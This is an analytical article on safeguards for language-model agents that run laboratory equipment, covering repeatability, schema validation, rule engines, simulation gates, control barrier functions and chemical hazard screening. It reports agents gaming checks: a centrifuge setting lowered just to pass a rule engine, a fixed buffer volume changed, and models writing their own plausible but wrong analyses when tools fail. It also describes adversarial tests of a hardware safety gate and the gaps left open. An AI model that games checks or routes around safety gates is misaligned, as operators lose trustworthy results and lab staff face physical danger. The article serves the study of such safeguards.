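GPT-5.5 changed its method between runs. It found one peak in the first run and two in the others, and it subtracted the background in several ways. Claude used a different spectral window each time. Gemini missed a unit conversion in all four runs and fitted the wrong part of the spectrum.

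Variation matters less when it is within the fitted exponent's uncertainty, which is about ±0.027. Claude's four values all lie within that distance of the tool's 1.025, while GPT-5.5's lowest value is 0.126 away, nearly five times the uncertainty. But Claude selected the wrong emission feature in most of its runs, so its exponent was close to the tool's despite a faulty analysis. Gemini's four answers were close to each other and all wrong. In both cases, agreement between runs would have been a misleading sign of correctness.

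The comparison also favored the fixed tool because it contained the researcher's whole procedure, while the chatbots received a short request that left the choice of method open. That advantage has little to do with tools, and a fairer test would remove it by giving the chatbots the same procedure in writing. Another fairer test would have a model write the analysis program once, let the researcher check it, and then rerun the saved program, which should be as repeatable as the fixed tool. The experiment is good evidence against asking a model to devise a new analysis each time, but weaker evidence that models can't follow a specified one.

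Adamidis and colleagues believe that more capable models won't solve the problem. But in an evaluation they cite of code-writing agents at an X-ray facility, GPT-4o-mini never completed the hardest task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed it 25% of the time, and OpenAI's o3 completed it every time. That large difference gives some reason to doubt their view, although an agent could complete a task every time without using the same method each time.

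A fixed tool reliably repeats its designers' mistakes. The developers of a photoluminescence tool interviewed the researcher who owned the procedure, asking thirty questions over two sessions, and seven of her answers contradicted what they had already built. For example, they had assumed the wrong peak shape and measured the peak's area where she used its height. These details were not written down. The first version would have returned the same unsuitable numbers on every run, and only someone who knew what the answer should look like could notice the problem. The corrected tool matched her manual exponent to within 0.02 and reduced about two weeks of work to minutes.

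The result also depends on what the model passes to the tool. The second program measures repeating patterns in electron microscope images, using a magnification that the model reads from a label in the image. If the model read ×40,000 as ×4,000 and the program had a calibration for both, every spacing would come out ten times too large, with no error message. Four matching runs provide little evidence of how often the model would pass a different input. By the same bound as before, they are compatible with it doing so in up to half of all runs.

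*Hierarchical automation of scanning probe microscopy through agentic orchestration and algorithmic control* (2026) used a design better suited to measuring the model's contribution. Its numerical scoring is deterministic, so the investigators repeated only the model's review of the data, ten times for each of seven files.

Adamidis and colleagues point out that when a tool fails, a model will look for another way to finish the job and may produce a plausible but incorrect result. They address this with a "skill file" containing instructions for responding to errors. The model may not follow these instructions, so if it can also run code, it might still write its own analysis unless the laboratory removes the code tool.

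A laboratory can also let an agent adjust a fixed analysis within limits. In *Autonomous adaptive spectral analysis with an LLM agent for self-driving laboratories* (2026), the agent first runs an existing script with its default settings to extract the Urbach energy, a measure of disorder in a semiconductor. If the fit fails, the agent may make a small change to certain predefined settings and run the script again. It must then accept the original or the repaired result, or report no value. It must also record every change and the reason for it. The agent doesn't see earlier results for the same samples, so it can't tune the fit until it reproduces a known answer. The method can still vary from run to run, but only in a few settings, and a person can see which ones changed.

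### Two flawed plates out of 480

OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company, applied a schema to a much larger set of real experiments. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, by Smith, Wong and colleagues, describes how GPT-5 designed mixtures to produce a fluorescent test protein more cheaply. The mixtures were for cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins from DNA and cell extract without living cells.

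GPT-5 specified only what went into each plate at Ginkgo's Boston laboratory. Ginkgo's staff wrote all the protocols for dispensing, incubating and measuring, and GPT-5 had no direct control over the robots. Each plate had 384 wells and held 78 different mixtures, each in four wells, plus controls and protein standards.

In OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026), a Pydantic schema checked each design that GPT-5 generated. It checked the plate's layout and controls, the number of replicates of each mixture, and whether the reagents were in stock and their volumes within the permitted range. Software then generated robot protocols from the designs that passed and were selected. The paper says the validation was meant to prevent "paper experiments", plausible-looking designs that the robots can't carry out. Because some designs failed, the team had GPT-5 generate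 twice as many as were needed.

The laboratory ran 480 of these plates in six rounds over six months, and the team later found fundamental flaws in two. In one, GPT-5 had reduced the volume of a base buffer, which was supposed to stay at 2 microlitres, to make room for other reagents. The volumes in the design still added up to the permitted 20 microlitres, but the robot put 2 microlitres of buffer in every well regardless, so the real mixtures exceeded the limit. The team added a rule to the schema to prevent a repeat. It would have been safer to give the model no way to set that volume, as the Toronto system did with its injection volume.

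The other flaw came from code that GPT-5 had written to help produce a design. The code divided by a million instead of a thousand when converting nanolitres to microlitres. Only two of the design's reagents, glucose and ribose, reached the wells, and no protein formed. The schema accepted the design because it had no rule that a mixture must contain the ingredients for making protein.

Two flawed plates out of 480 is about 0.4%, and Smith and colleagues partly credit the schema for the low rate. That seems reasonable, but the rate reflects GPT-5 and the schema together. They don't report how many designs the schema rejected or why, so GPT-5's own error rate and the share of errors the schema caught are unknown. The count also includes only flaws that somebody noticed after the experiment. All the authors are current or former employees of the two companies, which funded the work.

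The best mixture made the protein for $422 per gram, compared with $698 in the best earlier report. Some of the saving came from people, who improved the DNA template, the cell extract and several reagent stocks during the work.

The list of permitted reagents also grew during the project. GPT-5 could use only what was on the list, but it kept suggesting additions in its notes. The staff had it rank its suggestions, bought those that were commercially available and added them to the schema for later rounds. Several, including glucose and potassium phosphate, were in the best mixtures. Most of the enzymes it suggested were not for sale, so it could not test them.

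## Checking a valid command before it runs

A schema that checks one call at a time can accept a command that should not run given the current state of the equipment. For example, a liquid-handling robot has sealed a 96-well plate with plastic film, and the next command is to add 50 microlitres to well A1. The schema accepts the command because the plate exists, A1 is one of its wells and the volume is within range, but the pipette tip would hit the film. Similarly, the heat_to schema accepts a request to heat an empty vessel.

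Catching this error requires comparing the command with the laboratory's current state. Developers use four kinds of check, each of which needs different information.

| Check | What it needs | What it would do here | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review by a model | The plan, the user's request, written rules | Notice that the sealing step comes first | It overlooks the error, or changes a correct step |
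| Rule-based validation | A record of the current state, and a rule for the hazard | Reject transfers into plates marked as sealed | No rule covers the case, or the record is wrong |
| Simulation | The same record, and a model of the equipment and chemistry | Predict that the tip will hit the film | The model leaves out something important |
| Correction during execution | Live sensor readings, and often a model of how the device responds | Stop the tip when the force on it rises | The sensor is wrong, or the device can't correct in time |

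Review, rules and simulation all depend on a record that the plate is sealed. If someone sealed it by hand and didn't log it, only a sensor is likely to detect the film.

### When a model reviews the plan

*AutoLabs*, from a team at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, tests model review in some detail. The journal version was published in June 2026. A user describes an experiment in plain language, and a supervising model divides the work among five agents. They clarify the request, calculate amounts, arrange the vials, add heating and stirring, and write the final steps. Fixed code then turns those steps into a file for Big Kahuna, a commercial liquid-handling robot.

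The model's written instructions include the robot's limits, such as vial sizes and parameter ranges. The paper lists validation against hardware constraints among its safeguards, but it also explains that the system relies on these instructions instead of a schema or a programmatic validator. The paper acknowledges that the instructions can't guarantee compliance. The model could lose track of them in long conversations, so the team added a review at the end.

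The model can review its plan in two ways. In a guided self-check, it goes through a fixed list of seven topics, including units, waiting times and plate layout, and corrects the plan after each. In an unguided self-check, it uses a single general prompt to look for any mistake, and repeats the review until it finds nothing to change, up to a maximum of five times.

One of the test experiments shows the kind of mistake a review has to find. The user wants 500 microlitres of electrolyte containing 0.2% ethylene carbonate, which is supplied as a 1% solution. That requires 1 microlitre of ethylene carbonate, and therefore 100 microlitres of the solution. Models without special training in reasoning treated the solution as pure, which would lead the robot to dispense only 1 microlitre of it, even though the command could be well formed.

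The team compared 20 configurations of the system on five experiments, with ten runs each. The experiments ranged from a set of eight calibration samples to a timed synthesis on two plates, and their reference procedures had 6 to 21 steps. Nobody helped the agent during these runs. Whenever it asked a question, a script told it to use its best judgment.

The main score, F1, combines the share of the agent's steps that appear in the reference with the share of reference steps that the agent included. If an agent writes 22 steps and 19 of them match a 21-step reference, its F1 is 2 × 19 / (22 + 21), or 0.88. The second score is the error in the contents of the vials, as a fraction of the range of amounts in the reference. AutoLabs reached an F1 above 0.89 on difficult multi-plate syntheses. Averaged over all five experiments, the highest F1 of any configuration was about 0.87, and the lowest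 error in vial contents was about 0.03.

F1 counts every step equally, so an unnecessary addition of water lowers it as much as a missing heating step. Both were among the recurring errors in the study. In the example above, the agent left out two steps and added three. The draft could still be good, with only harmless differences, or it could leave out heating that the reaction needs.

According to the September 2025 preprint of *AutoLabs*, guided checks did more to correct the steps, and unguided checks did more to correct the amounts. Unguided checks cut the error in amounts by 37% for the simplest configuration and by more than half for the others. The style of checking may not fully explain this difference. The unguided check always used o3-mini, a reasoning model, even when the weaker GPT-4o had written the plan, and the preprint acknowledges that this probably contributed. Elsewhere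 in the study, replacing GPT-4o with o3-mini reduced errors in amounts by 75% to 83%. Separating the effect of the model from that of the checking style would require running both kinds of check with the same model.

A model reviewing a command can also fail to apply its own checklist. Agents that used o3-mini throughout tended to split water into several additions, although both their instructions and the self-check prohibited this. A short program that counted the additions of each chemical would have caught this every time.

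Retrieval, which here meant adding the procedures of three similar past experiments to the model's input, had mixed effects. In one configuration, it raised F1 by 4% to 12% on the four harder experiments. In another, according to R&D World's report on the journal version, it made the results worse, which the paper attributes to irrelevant or conflicting material. A similar experiment's procedure may show the right format but give the wrong temperature for the new experiment.

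Calculation tools helped in some experiments but hurt in another, where the agent queried a tool for "ammonia" instead of "28% ammonia" and got the wrong concentration.

Almost all of these results concern plans. R&D World reports that the robot fully executed two of the five experiments. The instruction files for the first four loaded every time, while the fifth had occasional problems. Loading a file shows that the robot can read it, but not that the vials end up with the right contents. An expert who worked with the system improved most of the plans but still overlooked missing stirring rates, caps assigned to the wrong plate and a delay that made the timers useless. Each of these errors is simple to check with a rule, if someone has written one.

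### Rules that send a program back

In *BioProAgent*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) combined model review with rules and used ordinary software to control the order of steps. BioProAgent is separate from BioAgent, the two-armed robot described earlier. A model first drafts a biology protocol, and another model call reviews the science. The model then converts the draft into machine commands. A rule engine compares each command with a registry of limits for 22 instruments, including pipetting robots, heaters and centrifuges, and fails the whole program if any command violates a limit.

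A finite state machine, software that moves between fixed stages by fixed rules, controls what happens next. If the program fails the physical checks, the model has to repair it before doing anything else. The state machine also limits which tools the model can use at each stage. The paper calls the gate an interlock, but it is part of the agent's software, not part of any device.

In one example, the model requested a centrifuge speed of 25,000 g for a rotor with a limit of 15,000 g. After the rule engine rejected the request, the model changed the speed to 15,000 g. In another, the model called for sealing a plate before transferring liquid into it, and the repair reversed the two steps.

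The second repair solves the problem, but the first may only make the program pass the check, because a sample that needs 25,000 g may not separate at 15,000 g in the same time.

Liu, Wang and colleagues tested BioProAgent in simulation. The table compares it with three other ways of using the same model, Gemini 3 Flash, to write instrument code. ReAct and AutoGPT are general-purpose agent designs, and both had the same tools as BioProAgent, including the rule engine.

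| System | Compliance with physical limits | Accuracy of parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt, no agent | 99.6% | 28.7% |
| ReAct | 21.0% | 10.3% |
| AutoGPT | 91.1% | 46.8% |
| BioProAgent | 95.6% | 61.0% |

The paper's abstract contrasts BioProAgent's 95.6% compliance with ReAct's 21.0%, but the plain prompt scored higher than both. The paper attributes this to the plain prompt's simple, conservative code. That is plausible, since even a program that does nothing would stay within every limit, so compliance has to be read together with accuracy. BioProAgent was the most accurate by a clear margin. Still, the gap between its 95.6% compliance and 61.0% accuracy suggests that many of its settings were acceptable to the instruments but differed from the reference protocol.

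The team also removed parts of the system to see what each contributed. Compliance fell from 95.6% to 90.2% without the verification steps and to 4.9% without the state machine. The plain prompt scored 99.6% with no state machine, so the 4.9% can't mean that a model without one is that dangerous. More likely, an agent built around the state machine seldom produces usable code without it.

A separate test used programs with deliberate violations. BioProAgent repaired 90% of the programs, and the other systems repaired none. A repair counted if it removed every violation serious enough to halt the work and scored above 80% for compliance, so minor violations could remain. Removing either the verification or the state machine left the compliance score at 78.2%, the same as before any repair.

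The most useful result came from a version of ReAct that could not finish until its program passed the rule engine. It repaired none of the rejected programs and got stuck in a loop every time. Blocking bad programs is not enough if the model can't write a good one. The team attributes these failures to the long instrument descriptions that filled the model's input. BioProAgent stores these descriptions elsewhere and gives the model short labels instead.

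BioProAgent completed all nine of the long protocols it was tested on, which averaged about 60 steps. By the earlier reasoning about clean records, its true failure rate could still be as high as 28%. The claim that unsafe execution has a probability near zero also depends on the registry containing every relevant physical limit and the system linking each name in the plan to the right device. If somebody swaps a centrifuge's rotor without updating the registry, a command to spin at an unsafe speed can pass every check.

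### Native code on trapped ions

Checking each command against a registry works best when there are few kinds of command, but physicists who trap single ions with electric fields and control them with lasers often need new programs, with timing down to nanoseconds. In *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code*, Wang, Qi and colleagues (2026) let an agent write such programs for ARTIQ, the control software that many of these laboratories use. These programs are close to the free-code end of the four levels of command, so most of the restrictions have to be applied after the agent writes them.

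In their system, every tool call needs an authorisation token tied to its exact contents before it can reach the hardware. If the agent changes a line after approval, the old token no longer matches and the program needs a new one. This prevents a common weakness of approvals, where the program that runs differs slightly from the one somebody checked.

QLab's *Can large language models (LLMs) safely run quantum experiments?* describes two ways to get a token. A person issues tokens for highly sensitive actions. For other actions, software runs the program in an isolated simulation of the hardware and issues a token if every operation is within preset limits.

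Running code in a simulation can expose problems that reading it might not. Suppose a program starts a laser setting at 0.1 and doubles it in a loop, and the limit is 1. No line explicitly sets the value above 1, but the fourth doubling raises it to 1.6, and the simulation would stop the program there.

At Duke University, the agent worked on a trapped calcium ion and a molecular ion made from calcium. It wrote and ran the code for laser cooling and spectroscopy and built a full set of calibrations. With some guidance from an operator, it also connected the experiment to a separate signal generator to cancel magnetic noise from the mains supply. This increased the time the ion kept its quantum state from about 180 microseconds to about 1.5 milliseconds. The team also ran the control system on an independent experiment with ytterbium ions, which showed that the interface could move to other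 hardware.

These physical results show that this kind of filter still allows useful work. The team also tested the filter on 1,932 scripts, most of them adversarial, to see what it would block. QLab reports that it approved every legitimate calibration script in the control set and blocked every unsafe or disallowed request.

The filter also approved some scripts that the 100% score doesn't count. QLab places these at the boundary of the system's protection. For some of them, safety depends on the operator's configuration or on a stated policy, and others exploit gaps that remain open. The score therefore depends partly on which scripts the team classed as unsafe requests. Another group of scripts passed the syntax checks, but the simulation couldn't evaluate them. The list of open gaps is probably more useful to another laboratory than the score, because it shows where a second safeguard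 is needed.

A simulated run also uses made-up measurements. If a program counts photons from the ion and uses the count to choose its next step, the hardware may take a branch that the simulation never entered. A laboratory can simulate every branch, if there are few enough, or check the limits again while the program runs.

The agent still needed help reframing problems, which Wang and colleagues found was a greater limitation than its knowledge of physics. The gate doesn't address this, since an agent can work on the wrong problem all day without exceeding any limit.

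### A heater at 78 °C

Approval before a run assumes that conditions won't change much before the run ends. *Safe-SDL* (2026), a framework that appeared in February, adds a check that continues during execution. It begins by defining the states in which the laboratory may operate, an idea it takes from driverless vehicles, where engineers call this an operational design domain. In symbols, the permitted states are

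C = {x : cᵢ(x) ≤ 0 for every i}

Here *x* is a list of everything relevant about the laboratory, such as temperatures, pressures, positions and stocks, and each *c*ᵢ expresses one limit. A maximum of 80 °C gives *c*₁ = *T* − 80, and a 100-millilitre flask gives *c*₂ = *V* − 100. If the flask holds 90 millilitres at 78 °C, then *c*₁ = −2 and *c*₂ = −10, so its state is permitted. Adding 15 millilitres would make *c*₂ equal to 5, so the validator should refuse the command.

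Being in a permitted state isn't enough, however. A flask at 79.9 °C that is warming by a degree per second is within the limit for another tenth of a second. Safe-SDL handles this with a control barrier function, *h*, which is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. The controller must choose its inputs so that

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −γ*h*

where γ is a positive constant. Far from the edge, *h* can fall quickly. Near the edge it has to fall slowly, and at the edge it may not fall at all. A system that starts inside and always obeys this rule stays inside.

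An invented heater shows how this works. The limit is 80 °C, so *h* = 80 − *T*. The flask is at 78 °C in a room at 20 °C, and its temperature follows

d*T*/d*t* = −0.001(*T* − 20) + 0.005*u*

with *u* the heater power in watts and time in seconds. The first term is heat lost to the room, and the second is heat from the heater. With γ = 0.05 per second, the rule becomes d*T*/d*t* ≤ 0.05*h*. At 78 °C, *h* is 2, so the flask may warm by at most 0.1 °C per second.

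Suppose the agent requests 100 W, which is within the heater's range. The flask would warm by 0.442 °C per second and pass the limit in about five seconds. The highest permitted power is 31.6 W, the largest *u* for which −0.058 + 0.005*u* ≤ 0.1. Safe-SDL picks the permitted input closest to the requested one, so the heater gets 31.6 W.

The controller repeats this calculation as the flask warms. The power falls towards 12 W, which balances the heat lost at 80 °C, and the temperature approaches the limit without crossing it. Below about 71 °C, the rule would have allowed the full 100 W. The rule therefore changes the agent's command only when necessary, although the flask takes longer to reach its final temperature.

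Suppose the flask contains a reaction that gives off enough heat to warm it by another 0.2 °C per second, and the equation omits this heat. The controller still allows 31.6 W, and the equation predicts that the flask will warm by 0.1 °C per second, but the real rate is 0.3 °C per second. The flask passes 80 °C after about eight seconds. By about 81 °C the controller has turned the heater off completely, but the temperature is still rising. If the reaction kept giving off heat at the same rate, the flask would continue to warm until heat loss balanced the reaction at 220 °C.

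The mathematics is still correct, but only for a flask with no reaction in it. Adding the reaction to the equation wouldn't be enough, because at 78 °C the rule would then require −8.4 W, and a heater can't remove heat. Control barrier functions require that some available input can always keep the system safe, and here none can. The laboratory would need active cooling or a way to slow the reaction.

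Smaller modelling errors do less damage. Unmodelled heating of 0.02 °C per second would take the flask to about 80.4 °C, and setting the limit slightly lower would compensate. A thermometer that reads 2 °C low would let the flask reach 82 °C while the controller registered 80 °C. Engineers can allow for such errors if they know their size roughly. An unknown reaction is harder to allow for, because there may be no good estimate of its heat.

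### Lock, simulate, test, execute

The laboratory can change between the check on a command and its execution. Safe-SDL therefore treats each command as a transaction, a database term for a set of changes that should either all happen or not happen at all. When the agent submits a request, the software locks the equipment involved and records its current state. It then simulates the whole operation, including the path to the final state, and tests the result against the permitted states. It sends the command only after this test passes, and aborts if the sensor readings differ too much from the prediction. Finally, it confirms that the equipment reached the intended state and releases the lock.

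In the sealed-plate example, the lock stops another process from applying the film after the transfer has passed its checks. The Toronto service used the same kind of lock, in a simple form, when it rejected a job while somebody else was using the chromatograph.

A database can undo a transaction that fails halfway, but laboratory software can't always undo a physical action. If a pump stops after delivering half the intended acid, the software can close the valve and record the abort, but the acid stays in the flask.

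Safe-SDL illustrates the sequence with a chemical synthesis in which an agent planned to inject all of a catalyst at once. The simulation predicted a temperature spike to 300 °C, so the software rejected the command. The agent then proposed adding the catalyst drop by drop over 30 minutes, and this plan passed. Slower addition limits how much heat the reaction can produce at any moment, which is the kind of control that the heater lacked.

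The simulation needed a good estimate of the reaction's heat to predict the spike. Safe-SDL accepts that new reactions may require cautious limits until somebody has measured them. This is awkward for a laboratory meant to find new reactions, because the simulation is least reliable for those reactions.

### What Safe-SDL's developers have tested

*Safe-SDL* presents the catalyst case as a documented intervention but doesn't name the reaction or give the quantities. Its other evidence is mostly indirect. It cites benchmarks in which language models fail to recognise laboratory hazards. These failures are a good reason to want a check outside the model, but they don't show that this check works.

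It also points to existing systems that use parts of the design. UniLabOS, an operating system for laboratories, checks resources and safety rules before an operation and uses sensors to verify the result afterwards. Safe-ROS applies formal verification (mathematical proof that software meets a specification) to safety functions in robots. These systems make the separate parts more credible, but they don't measure how many dangerous commands the combined framework would stop or how many good ones it would block.

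*Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, October 2026), a successor that shares a corresponding author with the first paper, is much more explicit about this. It describes four components and lists which parts of each exist.

| Component | Purpose | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenSDL | Sends commands to devices and logs them | Control engine, device adapters and logging exist; validation of full replay is pending |
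| LAM (Lab Action Model) | Produces robot movements and instrument calls from images, instructions and measurements | Proposed design; no trained model yet |
| Safe-SDL runtime gate | Checks commands beforehand and monitors them as they run | Proposed design; safety statistics are pending |
| L3-Bench | Tests complete experiments, including recovery from faults | Defined; full results are pending |

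The software that carries commands to devices exists, but the model has not been trained and there is no evidence on safety. Zhang and colleagues describe the expected benefits as hypotheses.

Their version of the gate monitors conditions that must hold throughout a period, including long waits when no command is running. It divides each safety margin by a set scale so that the margins can be compared, then acts on the smallest. Suppose the limits are 80 °C and a contact force of 5 newtons, with scales of 10 °C and 5 newtons. At 78 °C and 4.9 newtons, the scaled margins are 0.2 and 0.02. If the gate requires at least 0.05, it blocks further commands because of the force, even though the temperature margin is large enough. The gate also blocks commands when sensor data is missing or outdated, which addresses one weakness of the heater example. It still can't detect a hazard that its conditions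 don't cover, such as an unknown reaction.

L3-Bench is meant to supply the missing measurements. Investigators would introduce faults such as slipped grips, timeouts and overheating, and compare runs with the gate on and off. Runs without the gate would take place in simulation, or with real controllers connected to a simulated environment after a risk assessment. A gate that blocked every command would let no unsafe command through, but no experiment could run, so the plan also calls for measuring the rate of false alarms, the physical outcome of each experiment and the time it took.

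## Checks for dangerous chemistry

A pipetting robot can add 5 millilitres of one solution to 5 millilitres of another, stay within every limit on volume and position, and still start a reaction that boils out of the vial. Equipment limits describe what the machine can do without damage and don't account for how the liquids will react. The Toronto checks have the same gap. Liu and colleagues call them "operational rather than chemical" because they control which actions reach the instrument but not whether an experiment is hazardous.

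### How permitted steps add up to a hazard

Suppose two reagents give off 200 kilojoules of heat per mole when they react, and the mixture contains 0.1 mole of each per litre. Warming a litre of the mixture by one degree takes about 2 kilojoules, which is roughly right for an organic solvent. If no heat escapes, the temperature rises by

Δ*T* = 200 × 0.1 / 2 = 10 °C

If the same bottles contain solutions ten times as strong, the temperature rises by 100 °C, enough to boil many common solvents that start at room temperature. The robot receives identical commands in both cases, because a command to transfer liquid specifies a volume and a position but no concentration.

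Reactions can also become more dangerous at larger scale. A reaction produces heat throughout its volume but loses it through its surface. If a chemist makes 100 times as much in a vessel of the same shape, the surface grows only about 22-fold, so each millilitre loses heat roughly a fifth as fast. A larger batch of explosive material also contains more energy. Sigmann (2022), in *Communicating Safety Information*, describes an accident at Texas Tech University in which student researchers scaled up the synthesis of a potentially energetic compound about 100-fold. The material detonated and severely and permanently injured a graduate student.

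The order and speed of addition matter because they determine how much unreacted material is present at any time. Adding a reagent drop by drop, as in the catalyst example from *Safe-SDL*, helps only if each drop reacts as it is added. If the flask is too cold for the reaction to start, the drops accumulate, and all of the reagent may react at once when the flask warms. A limit on the dripping rate would not prevent this.

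Some software restricts the order of steps. *Risks of AI Scientists* (2024) gives the example of CLAIRify, the 2023 system in which GPT-3 wrote XDL plans and a verifier returned the errors. Such a constraint could require solvent to go into the flask before the reagent, but checking that there is enough solvent to absorb the heat requires a separate calculation.

### Accidents and deliberate misuse

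IUPAC, the international body that sets chemical names and standards, distinguishes safety from security in its *Guiding Principles of Responsible Chemistry*. Safety protects people and the environment from hazardous materials, and security protects chemicals from intentional misuse by people. A check for one can easily miss problems with the other. A safety check may pass a plan to make a banned substance because the procedure is safe for the person running it, and a check for bad intent may pass an ordinary teaching experiment at ten times the intended concentration.

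Accident checks and misuse checks also have to treat the user differently. Someone who wants to avoid an accident will usually give the true concentration and welcome a detailed explanation of what is wrong with the plan, so an accident check can return an error specific enough for the agent to fix the plan. But a detailed explanation could help someone with harmful intent, who may also lie, so a misuse check may have to refuse without much detail and alert a person.

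In 2023, Coscientist's developers gave practical examples of misuse risks and called for safety assurance for scientific agents. That same year, ChemCrow's developers added a safety tool that reviews the user's request to prevent the agent from making hazardous chemicals on a malicious instruction. Like the permission prompt in ReactionExecute, such a tool gives firm protection only if the program runs it regardless of the model's output. *Molecular LLM Agents* (2026) still cites ChemCrow when it lists possible safety gates, including checks for controlled chemicals and human approval before high-risk actions.

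SciGuard, another system from 2023, sits between the user and the model. According to Nanowerk (2025), it analyses the intent of a request, consults guidelines, regulations and chemical safety databases, and then decides whether the response should go through. Its developers also built a benchmark, SciMT-Safety, to test how safely scientific models respond. Intent is the hardest part to judge from text, since a toxicologist and a person who wants to poison somebody may ask about the same substance. The strictness of the filter therefore affects both how much legitimate research it blocks and how many harmful requests it lets through.

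### Lists, databases and compatibility rules

The simplest chemical check compares every starting material with a list of controlled or hazardous substances. It is fast, gives the same answer every time, and works well for the substances on the list. However, it misses unlisted dangerous substances. It also misses listed substances that form during the reaction, unless the software predicts the products and checks those too. A list without amounts also produces false alarms, because a trace of a toxic compound in a calibration standard triggers the same warning as a full bottle.

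Safety data sheets, the standard documents describing a chemical's hazards, contain more detail but are incomplete. AIChE's *Lies of Omission in Safety Data Sheets* points out that a chemical may have hazards its sheet doesn't list. Software can easily mishandle this by storing a missing entry as "not explosive", which treats missing data as evidence of safety. The program needs a third value for "unknown", and a rule for what the agent may do with substances marked this way.

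For such substances, toxicologists sometimes estimate the hazard from data on similar compounds, a method called read-across. *O-QT Assistant* (2026) describes a group of language-model agents that interpret data from the OECD's QSAR Toolbox, a program for making such estimates, and write reports on them. The system is meant for regulatory toxicology, so a reassuring report would be weak evidence that the compound won't react violently with the next reagent.

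Databases of past accidents can help identify dangerous combinations of substances that look harmless on their individual data sheets. For example, researchers confidentially report hazardous laboratory reactions in the free Chemical Safety Library offered by CAS, the American Chemical Society's information service. But the library includes a reaction only if it has already gone wrong and somebody has reported it, so it is least informative about new chemistry.

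A compatibility table, which records whether each pair of reagents may be mixed, is more systematic. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (2026) describes VERID, a system that enforces such tables in a simulation of the laboratory before a run and rejects combinations that could react hazardously.

Fifty reagents form 1,225 pairs, which a team of chemists could plausibly review. But some mixtures are dangerous only when a third substance is present, and 50 reagents form 19,600 groups of three. A table of reagent pairs can also miss hazards from reaction products. If A and B form C, and C reacts violently with D, a table that covers only the bottles on the shelf can mark A with D and B with D as safe and have no entry for C.

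Dangerous mixtures can also form in the waste container. A robot may run two separate experiments, each harmless, and rinse the residues of both into the same bottle. Neither plan includes mixing the residues, so a check that covers one plan at a time will miss the danger. The software would have to track the contents of the waste bottle as it does for any other vessel.

Tables also block safe work. Most acids and bases react with each other and release heat, but a table that forbids mixing them would block a routine titration with dilute solutions. Adding concentrations and amounts to the rules reduces these false alarms, but someone has to choose and justify many more thresholds.

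The Canadian company Redwood AI (2026) announced in November a commercial tool that combines several of these sources. For a reaction that the user draws or the company's software proposes, the tool gathers data-sheet information, structural warning signs and the results of rules written by chemists. Each rule has its own severity level and supporting evidence, which should make false alarms easier to recognise. The announcement gives no test results, and the company describes the output as a draft for qualified chemists and safety staff to review before any operational use.

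### Estimating heat and gas

A calculation can account for quantity, which a list can't. The formula above gives the worst-case temperature rise, when all the material reacts at once and no heat escapes. A check also needs a similar estimate for gas. Suppose a vial contains 10 millilitres of a solution with one mole of reagent per litre, and each mole of reagent releases a mole of gas. The reaction would produce 0.01 mole of gas, or about 240 millilitres at room temperature. If the vial is capped with 10 millilitres of empty space, the pressure rises by roughly 24 atmospheres. The commands to fill, cap and warm the vial can each be valid on their own, so checking them separately can miss this danger.

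Estimating the temperature rise takes only simple arithmetic, but it requires knowing which reactions will occur. An estimate for the intended reaction might predict a rise from 20 to 70 °C, which the solvent and vessel can withstand. If the product starts to decompose at 65 °C and releases more heat, the actual temperature will be much higher. As with the heater in the previous section, a wider safety margin may not cover a reaction left out of the estimate.

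Worst-case estimates raise false alarms mainly for small experiments, which lose heat quickly. For these, the total energy released is a useful second figure. Each well in the Toronto campaign contained 2 micromoles of p-toluidine in 0.2 millilitres of liquid. Even at 200 kilojoules per mole, the invented value used earlier, the reaction would release 0.4 joules and warm the liquid by about 1 °C. A litre of the stronger mixture from the first example would release 200,000 joules.

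Limiting each vessel to a small amount of material is a hazard control in its own right, and a simple one, because it doesn't require predicting the reaction. It wouldn't be enough for a very toxic gas, since even micromoles may be harmful.

### Review by a model or a chemist

A person or a language model can catch problems that no written rule covers, such as a heating step that makes sense only at a tenth of the scale. A model can read every plan at any hour, but its judgment may vary between runs. The essay *Safe(r) Self-Driving Labs* asks how a laboratory should respond when a model judges a protocol dangerous in one run but not in the next. Running the review several times and acting on any warning would catch more hazards but also raise more false alarms.

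False alarms matter more than they may seem to, because dangerous plans are usually rare. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 plans are dangerous, and a reviewer flags 90% of the dangerous ones and 10% of the safe ones. It flags 9 dangerous plans and 99 safe ones, so only about one alarm in twelve is real, and it misses one dangerous plan. A chemist who checks these alarms may well start to skim them. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 1% would make nearly half of the alarms real.

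A model may also treat a hazard as normal because it was common in the training data. University of York's *York study warns AI synthesis tools could lock-in toxic solvent use* (2026) reports research suggesting that tools trained on patents could make it harder for chemistry to end its historical reliance on hazardous solvents. The study concerns synthesis tools, but a reviewing model trained on the same literature might fail to flag those solvents.

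In June 2026, Kang, Leong and colleagues posted a ChemRxiv preprint on El Agente Seguro, an agent for chemical safety. Several people worked on both this agent and the Toronto chromatography system. Liu and colleagues suggest connecting the two so that a hazard assessment comes before the researcher approves a campaign's limits, but they have not tested this.

Assessing hazards at that point suits a campaign in which the reactions are already fixed. For the Toronto plate, the reviewer would have had to consider 24 reaction conditions and four controls, and the agent could not have added any later. Liu and colleagues' next step is to let the agent choose new conditions for an operator or a machine to prepare. A single assessment at the start would then have to cover every condition the limits allow, or the laboratory would have to repeat the assessment for each new reaction. In either case,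 a laboratory that wants to rely on a safety agent needs separate rates for missed hazards and false alarms, which it cannot get from a demonstration in which the agent recognises well-known dangers.

Human reviewers can also miss hazards that they have not worked with. ACS's *Identifying and Evaluating Hazards in Research Laboratories*, which the society wrote in response to recommendations from the US Chemical Safety Board, therefore encourages researchers to seek input from people with different experience. For example, an organic chemist may notice that a product is unstable, while an engineer may ask where any gas produced will go.

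Liu and colleagues cite *Steering towards safe self-driving laboratories*, a 2025 review by Leong and colleagues, and El Agente Seguro among work that emphasises human oversight, interlocks and auditable records of actions. An interlock can limit the damage when chemical screening misses a hazard, and a record of amounts, warnings and approvals lets people find out afterwards why a bad plan passed.

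### Safety questions and safe behaviour

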